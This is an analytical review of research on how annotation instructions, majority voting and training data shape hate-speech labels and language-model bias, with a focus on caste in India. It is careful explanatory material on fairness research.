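The problem persists in newer models. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, the 2026 study of 17 models, used 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, each with a human label and a written reason for it. One thousand comments were about gender, another thousand about religion, and the rest about politics, geopolitics and entertainment. The written reasons let a reader judge whether the human or the model was mistaken, which a label alone doesn't.

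The study sorted identities into 21 categories, such as female, male, Muslim and Hindu. One category, "Not Muslim and Hindu", groups Bangladesh's Buddhists and Christians together, so the results can't show whether a model is harsher towards one than the other. The study's five subjects didn't include caste. Model annotators may do worse on caste, since Vedula and colleagues found more bias on hints about caste than on any other kind of hint. A direct test would have models and Dalit annotators label the same veiled remarks about caste and explain their labels in writing.

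## How do instructions and majority votes shape the labels?

A label is an annotator's answer to a question about a text, given any information supplied with the text. Dataset makers choose the question and the information, then decide how to combine several annotators' answers into one label. Each of these choices can change the label even if the annotators stay the same.

### Whose opinion the question asks for

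Labels can change depending on whether annotators are asked if a post offends them or if it could offend someone else. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked both questions about 1,351 tweets. Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each tweet. They said tweets in African-American English offended them 26.9% of the time but could offend someone 42.5% of the time, a difference of almost 16 percentage points.

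The workers also agreed more about other people's reactions than about their own. Their kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 for what might offend anyone and 0.30 for what offended them. A team that wants high agreement therefore has a reason to ask about other people, but the annotators then have to guess the feelings of people they may not know.

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, describes Paul Röttger and colleagues' distinction between descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own opinions, and prescriptive guidelines, under which they all apply one rule. If the rule is that belittling someone's use of reservations is hateful, Rohit's "harmless" label on the reply to the doctor is a mistake, and a supervisor can correct it. If the team asked for his opinion, there is nothing to correct. Problems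 arise when a team asks for opinions and then treats the majority's opinion as a fact about the text.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

Sap and colleagues' 2019 study also tested how information about a tweet's author affects annotators' labels. One set of workers saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's dialect, with a note that dialect is a clue to the author's race. A third was instructed to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each set called tweets in African-American English offensive.

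| What the workers saw | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Chance could explain the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%, but the other three falls were statistically significant.

The result shows that context changes labels, but not that it makes them more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also deliberately included tweets that earlier annotators had called hateful or abusive, so the workers may have excused some real abuse. The dialect labels were a program's estimates. A stronger test would compare the ratings with those of Black readers who use the dialect.

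Grace might have understood the reply to the doctor if she had known that a stranger was addressing someone from a Dalit family. If anybody knows this, the team could put it in a short note without restoring the doctor's name. *The Uli Dataset* approached a similar problem by asking annotators to judge a post both as if it were aimed at someone of a marginalised gender or sexuality and as if it weren't.

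### Whether the list includes caste

Platforms' rules also show how much a list of protected groups matters. Kain, Narayan and colleagues (2021), in *Online caste-hate speech*, a report from India's Centre for Internet and Society, traced when the large platforms began to mention caste. (The centre discloses that it receives research grants from Facebook India.)

Facebook entered India in 2006 but added caste to its hate-speech policy only in August 2018. In 2020 it banned some dehumanising comparisons based on caste, dropped that ban later that year without saying why, and restored it in January 2021. Twitter added caste in January 2020. The earliest archived copy of YouTube's policy, from November 2019, already includes caste. In 2019, an annotator applying Twitter's rules would have had no category for the reply to the doctor, but a year later could have marked the same words as hateful.

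The forms for reporting abuse changed more slowly than the policies. In August 2021, Twitter's form still listed race and gender but not caste. People interviewed by Kain and colleagues said racist or sexist abuse was easier to report, and that this discouraged them from reporting caste abuse. A dataset built from users' reports would therefore contain too little caste abuse.

No experiment appears to have directly measured how the word "caste" in the instructions affects annotators. Such an experiment would be inexpensive, because it needs only two groups to label the same posts under instructions that differ in that one word.

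### Caste abuse without slurs

Adding caste to the list of protected characteristics achieves little if the annotation instructions define caste hate by slurs. Kain and colleagues interviewed 12 scholars and activists, ten of them Dalits, about the abuse they receive online. Much of that abuse contains no words that would be on a list of slurs.

| Form | Example | Why a slur list misses it |
|---|---|---|
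| Taunts about reservations | "Quotawala" or "reservation-wala" | The words refer to a legal right |
| Altered words | "Dull-it" for Dalit, or "Bhimte", from the greeting "Jai Bhim" | Abusers can always invent new ones |
| Ordinary words | In Rajasthan, "kandha" (onion) for the Mali caste | The word is usually harmless |
| Attacks on a symbol | Memes that insult B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who helped to draft India's constitution | The target is a historical figure |
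| Telling people to leave | "Go back to the jungle", to an Adivasi | The remark names no group |
| Dismissal | Answering an argument by mocking the writer's surname | The insult depends on the conversation |

The interviews show which forms exist, but not how common each one is. Equality Labs, an anti-caste organisation, found in 2019 that taunts about reservations made up 40% of the casteist hate speech it collected on Facebook.

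A team could add "quotawala" to its word list, but adding "onion" would also flag recipes. Lists also go out of date, because abusers change their words to avoid punishment. One interviewee said people call Pasmanda Muslims (Muslims from oppressed castes) "Pasanda", the name of a dish. A reader can't always tell whether the writer means the people or the food.

Instructions can instead describe what a remark implies, for example that someone didn't earn a post because of caste. Annotators may then mark political argument as hate. "Reservations should depend on income" is a position on policy, whereas "quota doctors kill patients" is an attack on a group, and many real posts fall between the two. Pairing examples of policy arguments with examples of attacks would help annotators more than a longer definition. Dismissal is even harder to label, because an annotator who sees each reply on its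 own can't know that the writer has ignored the argument.

### One label for two targets

Instructions also determine which distinctions a dataset can record. *Overview of Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection* (Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to build models that classify Tamil YouTube comments. Each of the dataset's 7,875 comments has a single yes-or-no label, which marks 3,005 as hate speech about caste or migration and 4,870 as not. *Detecting caste and migration hate speech in low-resource Tamil language* (Chakravarthi, Rajiakodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that "migration" here means moving within India.

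A person can be a target of one of these prejudices and express the other. One of the organisers' examples of hate against migrants calls for the banishment of North Indians. The same commenter also says roughly "I am a Parayan", in words that the English translation leaves in Tamil. The Parayans are a Dalit caste, and their name is the source of the slur "pariah". The comment appears to be a Dalit's attack on migrants, but it gets the same label as an attack on Dalits would. A model could learn to treat the name Parayan itself as a sign of hate, as with the word "Dalit" in the earlier example.

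A joint label can also hide a model's failures. Suppose a test contains 2,400 hateful comments about migrants and 600 about caste. A model that finds 95% of the comments about migrants but only 40% of those about caste still finds 84% overall.

The best system in the 2024 contest had a macro-F1 score of 0.82, and the best in 2025 had 0.881. F1 combines the share of hateful comments a model finds with the share of comments it flags that are actually hateful, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for both labels. Neither score shows how well the winner detects hate about caste. Macro-F1 also doesn't separate veiled insults from open ones, so it can't support the conclusion in *Findings of the Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection* (Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2025) that such systems can find even subtle and hidden hate.

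The organisers also reworded the definitions between the two contests. In 2024, "not hate speech" meant a comment that wasn't aimed at any caste or migrants, so a friendly remark about a caste fitted neither label. In 2025 it meant a comment without discriminatory or derogatory remarks, which includes friendly ones. The comments seem to be the same, since *Hinterwelt@LT-EDI 2025* (Amin, Aftahee and colleagues, 2025) again gives a total of 7,875.

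If the annotators followed the earlier wording, they may have marked some neutral mentions of a caste as hateful. One of the 2024 examples of caste hate reads, in translation, "Why do you want to separate the Mukkulathor?" The Mukkulathor are a group of allied castes, and the question contains no obvious insult.

One unusual strength of the dataset is that the organisers deliberately chose annotators from both marginalised and dominant castes. Three people labelled each comment, and agreement was high (alpha = 0.834). This is evidence that people of different castes can agree on much caste abuse when they apply a common rule.

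The agreement between annotators is weaker evidence than it looks. If one annotator saw an insult to a caste and another saw an insult to migrants, the joint label counted them as agreeing. The organisers also searched for videos using terms such as "vadakan" (North Indian) and the names of castes and caste disputes, and the comments under such videos may be unusually blunt and so easier to agree on. The overview doesn't compare the votes of annotators from different castes, so readers can't tell whether the remaining disagreements followed caste lines.

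### When members of the same community disagree

Some communities have reclaimed slurs, and their members use them among themselves with affection or pride. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs against their own groups. Black annotators judged posts with the n-word, LGBTQIA+ annotators judged the f-word, and women judged the b-word. Each slur had 100 posts and six to nine annotators.

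The annotators said whether each use was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author didn't. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
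| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The highest figure, 0.33, was also the highest for any question in the study. (The negative figure for the n-word needn't mean a fierce dispute. If nearly everyone would report nearly every such post by an outsider, chance agreement is already so high that alpha can fall to zero.)

Annotators generally wanted fewer posts with the f-word or the n-word reported if the author was a member of the group the slur targets. But they still disagreed about which ones, so revealing the author's identity would not have made them agree. It was also unclear who counted as a member. One trans interviewee did not use the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men.

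Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One person took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The annotators also had no training, and they left about 12% of the required answers about the b-word blank. Alpha would probably have been higher with longer extracts and clearer rules.

Chance and colleagues recruited all the annotators through networks for people who work in AI, so the annotators don't represent their communities. This makes their low agreement more striking, since we might expect people with similar education and jobs to agree more than a whole community would. A team that adds one Dalit annotator to each panel gets that person's view of caste insults, which other Dalits may not share.

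### What a majority vote does to a minority

Even if all Dalits did agree, a majority vote could still overrule them. India's 2011 census classed 16.6% of the population as Scheduled Castes. Suppose that a project's annotators match this share exactly, and that it draws three of them at random for each text. The probability that none is from the Scheduled Castes is:

0.834 × 0.834 × 0.834 = 0.58

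The probability that at least two of them are is:

(3 × 0.166² × 0.834) + 0.166³ = 0.074

So 58% of the texts get no Scheduled Caste annotator, and only about 7% get a majority of them. More annotators per text would solve one problem and worsen the other:

| Annotators per text | No SC annotator | Some, but not a majority | SC majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 35% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 56% | 3.5% |
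| 11 | 14% | 86% | 0.5% |

With 11 annotators, someone from the Scheduled Castes sees most texts but is almost always in a minority.

Being in a minority affects the label only if the majority disagrees. For example, if 80% of Scheduled Caste annotators but only 30% of others would call a veiled insult hateful, a random panel of three would label it hateful by majority vote 33% of the time, and a random panel of 11 only 21% of the time. A panel of three Scheduled Caste annotators would do so 90% of the time. If 60% of the others called it hateful, the random panel of three would label it hateful 70% of the time.

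These rates are invented, but they show that a representative pool protects a minority's judgement only when enough of the majority shares it. In the example with rates of 80% and 30%, reserving one of the three places for a Scheduled Caste annotator raises the share of "hateful" labels only from 33% to 43%, because the other two annotators can still outvote that person.

A majority vote can also wrongly label posts as offensive. If outsiders find a reclaimed slur offensive, they can outvote members of the group who consider it harmless, and a model may then learn to remove the group's own posts.

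### Keeping the disagreement

Disaggregated labels let later users count the votes differently, but only for the texts in the dataset. A platform also needs predictions for new posts, and a model can learn to predict how different annotators would label them.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on annotator disagreement. The oldest approach assumes that each text has one true label and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. A model infers the true label by estimating each annotator's error rate and giving more weight to the reliable ones. This works well for careless annotators. But if an annotator regularly sees insults that most others miss, the model may overestimate their error rate and give their labels less weight.

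Newer models predict each annotator's answer instead:

P(answer | text, annotator)

For the reply to the doctor, such a model might give a 90% chance that Meena would choose "hateful" and a 20% chance that Rohit would. Some of these models have a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. This design needs many labels from each person, but annotators on large projects often supply only about 20. Other models describe each annotator with a list of numbers. People who label alike get similar lists, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's.

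*Jury Learning* (2022) lets a platform choose the make-up of an imaginary jury. The model predicts each juror's vote from the text and from annotators' identities and demographic data, then counts the votes. When judging posts about Dalit women, a platform could in principle fill half the seats with Dalit women, if it had enough labels from them to predict their votes.

A model can also predict the share of people who would object. Bhandari reports that Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, learned from such shares, so a text that three out of ten annotators called toxic had a score of 0.3 in its training data. This score shows that some people objected, but not who they were.

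Some disagreement is just error. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks. A model that reproduced every answer would reproduce these errors too.

### Whether demographic data improves predictions

Using annotators' demographic data would be worth the loss of privacy only if it improved the predictions. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tested this on two of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, Measuring Hate Speech and the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues. Their model received the text together with several facts about the annotator, including education, politics, age, gender and race. Training moved two annotators' representations closer together when they gave a text the same label and further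 apart when they didn't.

On hate speech, they reported F1 scores for individual annotators' labels of 0.415 for a model that used only the text and had learned from majority labels, 0.608 for one with a separate output for each annotator, and 0.725 for the new model. But these figures come from one method of turning text into numbers, Sentence-BERT. An appendix repeats the comparison with two others.

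| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, the gain on hate speech shrinks to about 0.01, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. The headline gain therefore comes mostly from a very weak text-only model. Labelling every test comment hateful would score about 0.60, well above 0.415. On toxicity, the gain is still 0.03 to 0.04 with the other encoders, but labelling every comment toxic would score about 0.62, close to the best model's 0.645.

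It's also unclear whether the model learned about groups. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the training and test texts separate but not the annotators, and nearly everyone who labelled the hate-speech test set had also labelled training texts. Few annotators share the same education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality, so the combination can almost identify a person, and the model may have used it to predict individuals' labelling habits.

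Earlier work is consistent with this. In 2023 Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from adding single attributes such as age or gender to a model, and Zhang and Çöltekin argue that richer combinations are needed. But according to Xu and Jurgens, a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given demographic data seemed to rely more on signals about individual annotators than on patterns shared by a group. A fairer test would be to exclude some annotators from training entirely and check whether their demographics help predict their labels.

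The evidence on minorities is even weaker. Non-binary annotators supplied only 64 of the 10,359 labels in the hate-speech test, and Zhang and Çöltekin warn against drawing conclusions from such small groups. A model with labels from only a few Dalit annotators might fall back on stereotypes of what Dalits think, a risk Xu and Jurgens describe for small groups in general.

### The platform still has to decide

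The main objection to using disaggregated labels for moderation is that even if a platform could predict perfectly how Meena, Rohit and Grace would vote, it would still have to decide whether the reply stays up. Bhandari argues that a moderation system needs prescriptive guidelines, with precise rules that draw on local hate-speech law, and that opinion-based labels suit research on how people differ. Users can also read and challenge a written rule, which is harder to do with the predicted votes of an imaginary jury.

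Predicted disagreement among annotators can show where a rule needs review. If a model predicted that most Dalit annotators would object to a post and most others would not, the platform could send it to a moderator who knows about caste instead of relying on an average score. The moderator would still need a rule for deciding the case.

Another option is to let users set their own filters. The doctor could then avoid such replies, but her colleagues and patients would still see them. Chance and colleagues cite research in which a participant objected to a separate switch for the n-word because it would also hide Black users' reclaimed uses of the word.

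A platform could instead remove whatever most members of the targeted group would call hateful. That would protect the doctor if most Dalits shared Meena's view. But it would also let members of a dominant caste demand the removal of posts that criticise caste privilege, unless the rule considered each group's position in the hierarchy. The rule would also override members who disagree with their group's majority.

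## Do models inherit bias from their data?

The story of the reply to the doctor relied on the assumption that a filter trained on mistaken labels would repeat the mistakes. Finding the same bias in the labels and in the model doesn't prove that the model learned it from the labels, because both could have got it from another source. To test this, researchers have to change the data and see whether the model changes too. They have done this several times with labels, but seldom with the huge corpora used to train language models.

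Most recent hate-speech classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large corpus, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier's bias comes from the labels, the corpus or both.

### Stereotypes, labels and errors

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) looked for stereotypes in individual annotators' labels, the combined labels of a large dataset, and the errors of classifiers trained on that dataset.

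The researchers first asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and women, on scales from 1 to 8. They combined the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness into a "warmth" score and used the rating for intelligence as a "competence" score. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers had picked posts that earlier annotators disagreed about, where stereotypes could easily influence the labels.

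For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they assigned 3% more hate labels to posts about it, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth ratings had no significant effect. The effect on hate labels is small. Someone who gave a group 8 for competence would assign about 23% more hate labels than someone who gave it 1, or roughly 3.7 posts out of 7 instead of 3.

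The researchers then analysed the full Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. This time they measured stereotypes using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They scored each group by how close its name was to 192 words about competence and 184 about warmth. The highest competence score was 0.22, for "man". They estimated that if a group scored 0.1 higher, the odds that annotators disagreed about a post mentioning it were 41% lower, and the odds that the majority called the post hateful were 54% lower.

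The trained annotators therefore assigned fewer hate labels to posts about groups stereotyped as competent, while the untrained participants had assigned more. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that training made the annotators more alert to attacks on marginalised groups. They also point out that Gab users may attack those groups more often, in which case the labels could be correct and the pattern would not be evidence of annotation bias.

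Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the corpus and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. Classifiers built on the language model BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". All three kinds raised more false alarms about groups that the word vectors placed further from warmth and competence. A one-point rise in competence went with 20% fewer false alarms for BERT, 14% fewer for a similar model, RoBERTa, and 9% fewer for a simpler classifier that only weighs the words in a post. But if these scores were on the same scale as before, any two groups would differ by much less than a point, and the real differences in false alarms would be a few per cent at most. Higher competence scores went with more missed hateful posts in some models and fewer in others.

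These also count as errors only by the majority's judgment, which can itself be wrong, as with the reply to the doctor. The researchers didn't change the labels and retrain, so they can't show that annotators' stereotypes caused the errors. But the simple classifier had no pretraining, so it must have learned its pattern from the labelled posts, either from the labels or from which groups appeared in hateful posts.

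### Training on different people's labels

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, did change the labels while keeping the comments the same. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments that many people had checked for personal attacks. One version of the training data used labels from six men for each comment, another used labels from six women, and a third used labels from three of each. They trained 20 classifiers on each version, drawing new annotators each time, and did the same with groups based on first language, age and education.

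The table shows average F1 scores on comments that both groups had labelled.

| Groups compared | Trained on the first group | Trained on the second group | Trained on both | p-value, first against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.83 |
| Native, non-native English speakers | 0.816 | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.001 |
| Under 30, over 30 | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.879 | < 0.001 |
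| High school or less, more than high school | 0.873 | 0.839 | 0.850 | < 0.001 |

Gender made no detectable difference, but the other three characteristics did. The very small p-values are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the classifiers in each row learned from the same comments. Training more classifiers would shrink the p-values without showing that the result holds for other comments.

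It's also doubtful that the groups had different ideas of what an attack is. If they had, classifiers trained on a group's labels should have been the best at predicting that group's labels. Instead, classifiers trained on native speakers' labels were better even at predicting non-native speakers' labels (0.818 against 0.786). With age and education too, one group's labels produced better classifiers regardless of whose labels they had to predict. Al Kuwatly and colleagues think non-native speakers missed some attacks that native speakers noticed.

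An experiment on the labelling form provides the clearest evidence that labels shape models. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), researchers randomly assigned annotators to one of five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language, then trained BERT models on each set of labels. The share of hateful labels differed considerably between versions, and so did the models' performance and predictions. Because the assignment was random, differences in the annotators' backgrounds are unlikely to explain these results.

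In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. They then tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants.

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and models tuned on men's ratings wrote slightly more toxic text than models tuned on women's. The difference was 0.035, about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from tuning on everyone's ratings. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, as did models tuned on white participants' ratings compared with those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Each participant rated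 only five answers, so the groups didn't rate exactly the same ones, which could account for some of the differences.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well (0.229), so the training data didn't need to show who disagreed, as long as each label reflected everyone's view. Training only on answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but this method also discarded the 85% of answers on which raters disagreed.

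Changing the labels therefore changes the model. The evidence that annotators' demographic group has a large effect on the model is much weaker, as it was for the labels. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found that giving a hate-speech classifier information about its annotators' demographics helped most when there was plenty of training data and the same kinds of annotators appeared in training and testing. In other conditions, the information acted like noise.

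### From text to language models

The main evidence on Indian stereotypes in corpora comes from Bhatt and colleagues. They asked six annotators which word pairs, such as "Bihari" and "labourer", were widely held stereotypes, then counted how often the two words of each pair occurred in the same sentence in Wikipedia (174 million sentences) and in English-language Indian news and magazines (54 million). Average counts were lowest for pairs that no annotator called a stereotype and rose with the number of annotators who did. The trend also appeared with a measure that corrects for common words occurring together by chance.

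They then gave two language models, mBERT and MuRIL, sentences with a gap, such as "Biharis are most likely to work as ___", and checked whether the stereotyped word was among each model's top five answers. Again, the more annotators had called a pair a stereotype, the more often the word appeared in the top five, apart from a slight dip for mBERT at three or more votes. The pattern was similar for traits that students in Bombay had associated with regional and religious groups in a 1977 survey.

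The text and the models thus favour the same kinds of pair, but this doesn't prove that the models learned the pattern from the text. The researchers compared averages and didn't test whether the models predicted the pairs that were most common in the text. Some popular pairs, like "Hindu" and "pandit", are also close to definitions, and a model that links those words has learned ordinary vocabulary.

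MuRIL has the same architecture as mBERT but was trained on more Indian text, and it gave stereotyped answers more often. It may have learned more stereotypes from that text, or it may just have learned more about all Indian groups. To find out which, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models on corpora that mention the groups equally often but portray them differently.

All these pairs were about region or religion because the team had tried and failed to collect caste stereotypes. They used a different test for caste.

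### Swapping one word

A term-swapping test changes the group named in a sentence and leaves the rest alone. Bhatt and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT, a small model tuned to score how positive a sentence is. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected real sentences from the Indian news corpus that contained a group's name. They took 150 for each of seven caste terms and 200 for each of six religions, so that no group's usual topics would dominate.
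2. They replaced the name in each sentence with each of the other names in turn. "Gujarati people love food", for example, became "Kashmiri people love food".
3. The model scored every version.
4. They calculated how far each name shifted the score.

Suppose "The Brahmin family opened a shop" scores 0.70 and "The Dalit family opened a shop" scores 0.60. The sentences differ by only one word, so that word must have caused the drop.

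In the real test, among the caste terms, "OBC" and "Dalit" lowered the scores most clearly. Among religions, "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered them, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them. Prejudice against minorities alone doesn't fully explain the religious result, since Hindus are India's majority and Christians are a small minority.

Some swaps also produce odd sentences, which may get odd scores. For example, a report on quotas for OBC students makes little sense if "OBC" is replaced with "Brahmin". More importantly, the test shows that a model reacts to a word but not when it learned the association. DistilBERT could have learned it during pretraining or while being trained to score sentiment.

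DistilBERT, mBERT and MuRIL are small models from before 2022, but caste also affects the output of newer models. *Sima AIunty* (2026) audited versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen by having them rate possible marriage partners. Ratings fell as the caste distance between the partners grew, and fell most for Dalit candidates. For social acceptance, each step of distance lowered a candidate's score by about 0.3 points with GPT and by 0.75 to 0.95 points with Gemini. Even if a low social acceptance score accurately predicts the reaction of many Indian families, a matchmaking site that used these scores to rank people would still put Dalits at a disadvantage.

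Researchers have also begun to swap two terms at once. One test in *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) varies both caste (Brahmin or Dalit) and class (rich or poor working class), giving four personas that are otherwise identical. Comparing them shows whether being called Dalit has a different effect on a poor persona than on a rich one. The paper's broader audit had found no such interaction for caste, but the paper attributes this to small numbers and recommends targeted swaps for studying caste.

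### How much comes from the text, and how much from later training?

After pretraining, developers tune a language model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Researchers disagree about how much this changes the biases from pretraining.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias about occupations from a model's training data to its output. They could do this because the makers of the model, OLMo 7B, had published its training corpus. They counted how often male and female words appeared in sentences with each of 220 occupations, and found that female words were more common for only 28. They then used the original model and two tuned versions to generate over three million texts about the same occupations.

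Their bias score measures the distance from an even split, so an average of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 75:25.

| | Average score | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 0.25 | Mostly towards men |
| Model before tuning | 0.35 | More strongly towards men |
| Tuned on example conversations | 0.21 | Closer to real employment figures |
| Also tuned on preferences | 0.25 | Mostly towards women |

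The corpus and the fully tuned model have the same score but lean in opposite directions. The conversations used for tuning were less lopsided than the corpus, with 61% male words, which may explain part of the shift. This suggests that the bias comes from pretraining and that a much smaller amount of later data can reverse it, although jobs such as construction stayed more male than others.

Two details of the method make the changes less certain. Thaler and colleagues discarded any generated text that contained both male and female words but didn't apply this rule to the corpus, which could make the output look more one-sided than the data. They also gave the untuned model half-finished sentences but asked the tuned models questions, so some of the apparent effect of tuning could come from the wording of the prompts.

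Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that pretraining affects a model's biases more than instruction tuning does. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data. They found the same pattern with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

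However, most of the 32 biases they measured were errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Only a few concerned social groups. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so the result can't be attributed to the text alone.

Tuning may also narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,442 open questions, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then counted the questions for which one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of such questions was 17.8% after pretraining and 35.8% after tuning on examples. Two further stages of training raised it to 46.2% and then 51.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the share was 77.7%.

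Most of the answers that became dominant during tuning stopped being dominant when the researchers rephrased the question. Those that stayed dominant were more likely to date from pretraining. This evidence concerns butterflies, not caste, but if tuning has the same effect on characters in stories, it could make a model's usual choice of caste more predictable even if the tuning data never mention caste.

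### Why 60:40 can become 100:0

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate rule picks the word. Suppose a model is writing the sentence "The new doctor came from a ... family", and gives "Brahmin" a probability of 60% and "Dalit" 40%. If the rule picks at random according to these probabilities, 1,000 runs will produce about 600 Brahmin doctors and 400 Dalit ones. If the rule always picks the most likely word, all 1,000 doctors will be Brahmin, even though the model and its data are the same.

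Many systems use a setting called temperature, T, to choose something in between. It changes the odds between two words like this:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

The old odds here are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

| Temperature | Brahmin doctors | Dalit doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% | 0% |

Another common setting keeps only the most likely words that together reach, say, 90% of the probability. It would not change the 60:40 split, but it would eliminate a group with a 5% share if one other group had the remaining 95%.

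Seth and colleagues interpret the surplus of dominant castes in GPT-4's stories as a winner-take-all effect of this kind. It is less clear how often the way a model chooses words has such an effect. In Thaler and colleagues' experiment, the generation settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in gender, but none of the settings made the model always choose the likeliest word. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested that setting in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, using stories about 60 occupations written by Qwen2.5-7B. The share of women rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%.

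This is possible because the rule applies to each prompt separately. If a model gives every prompt the same 60:40 split, the minority disappears. But if it almost always writes a woman for 60% of the prompts and a man for the other 40%, the rule has little to amplify, and the overall split stays at 60:40. An audit that reports only the overall share doesn't distinguish between these two models.

Generation can add more bias in diffusion language models, a newer type that fills in the words of a text in any order instead of from left to right. One of them, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but only 21% of the stories it wrote had a female manager. By default, LLaDA keeps the words it is most confident about and predicts the rest again later. Che and colleagues found that, as a result, it tends to fill in words that suggest a man before it chooses the first "he"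 or "she". When they made the model choose the pronoun first, the bias from generation almost disappeared.

Changing a model's sampling settings can't remove a bias that is already in its probabilities. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured 7 when repeatedly asked for a random digit. Raising the temperature to 1.5 spread the answers out, but 7 was still the most common.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

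To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the corpus, the tuning data and the generation rule independently. Itzhak and colleagues considered training the same model on different corpora but called it too costly. Small models may now make it affordable. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on a small corpus acquire biases in much the same way as BERT, though the small corpus mentions Black people and Muslims much less often than BERT's does.

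A test for caste could start with two copies of one corpus. In the second copy, editors would replace stereotyped sentences about Dalits with other sentences about Dalits, so that the number of mentions stayed the same. The researchers would train identical models on each copy, tune them on one of two instruction sets, and repeat everything with five random starting points, which makes 20 models. They would then read off the probability that each model gives to a Dalit character being a sanitation worker. The results might look like this invented example:

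| | First instruction set | Second instruction set |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 40% | 30% |
| Edited corpus | 20% | 10% |

Here the corpus accounts for 20 percentage points and the tuning for 10. To measure the effect of generation, the researchers would have the same models write stories under several generation rules and compare the share of sanitation workers in the stories with the models' probabilities. If the probability was 40% for the original corpus and the first instruction set, but the share under one rule was 75%, generation would account for the extra 35 points.

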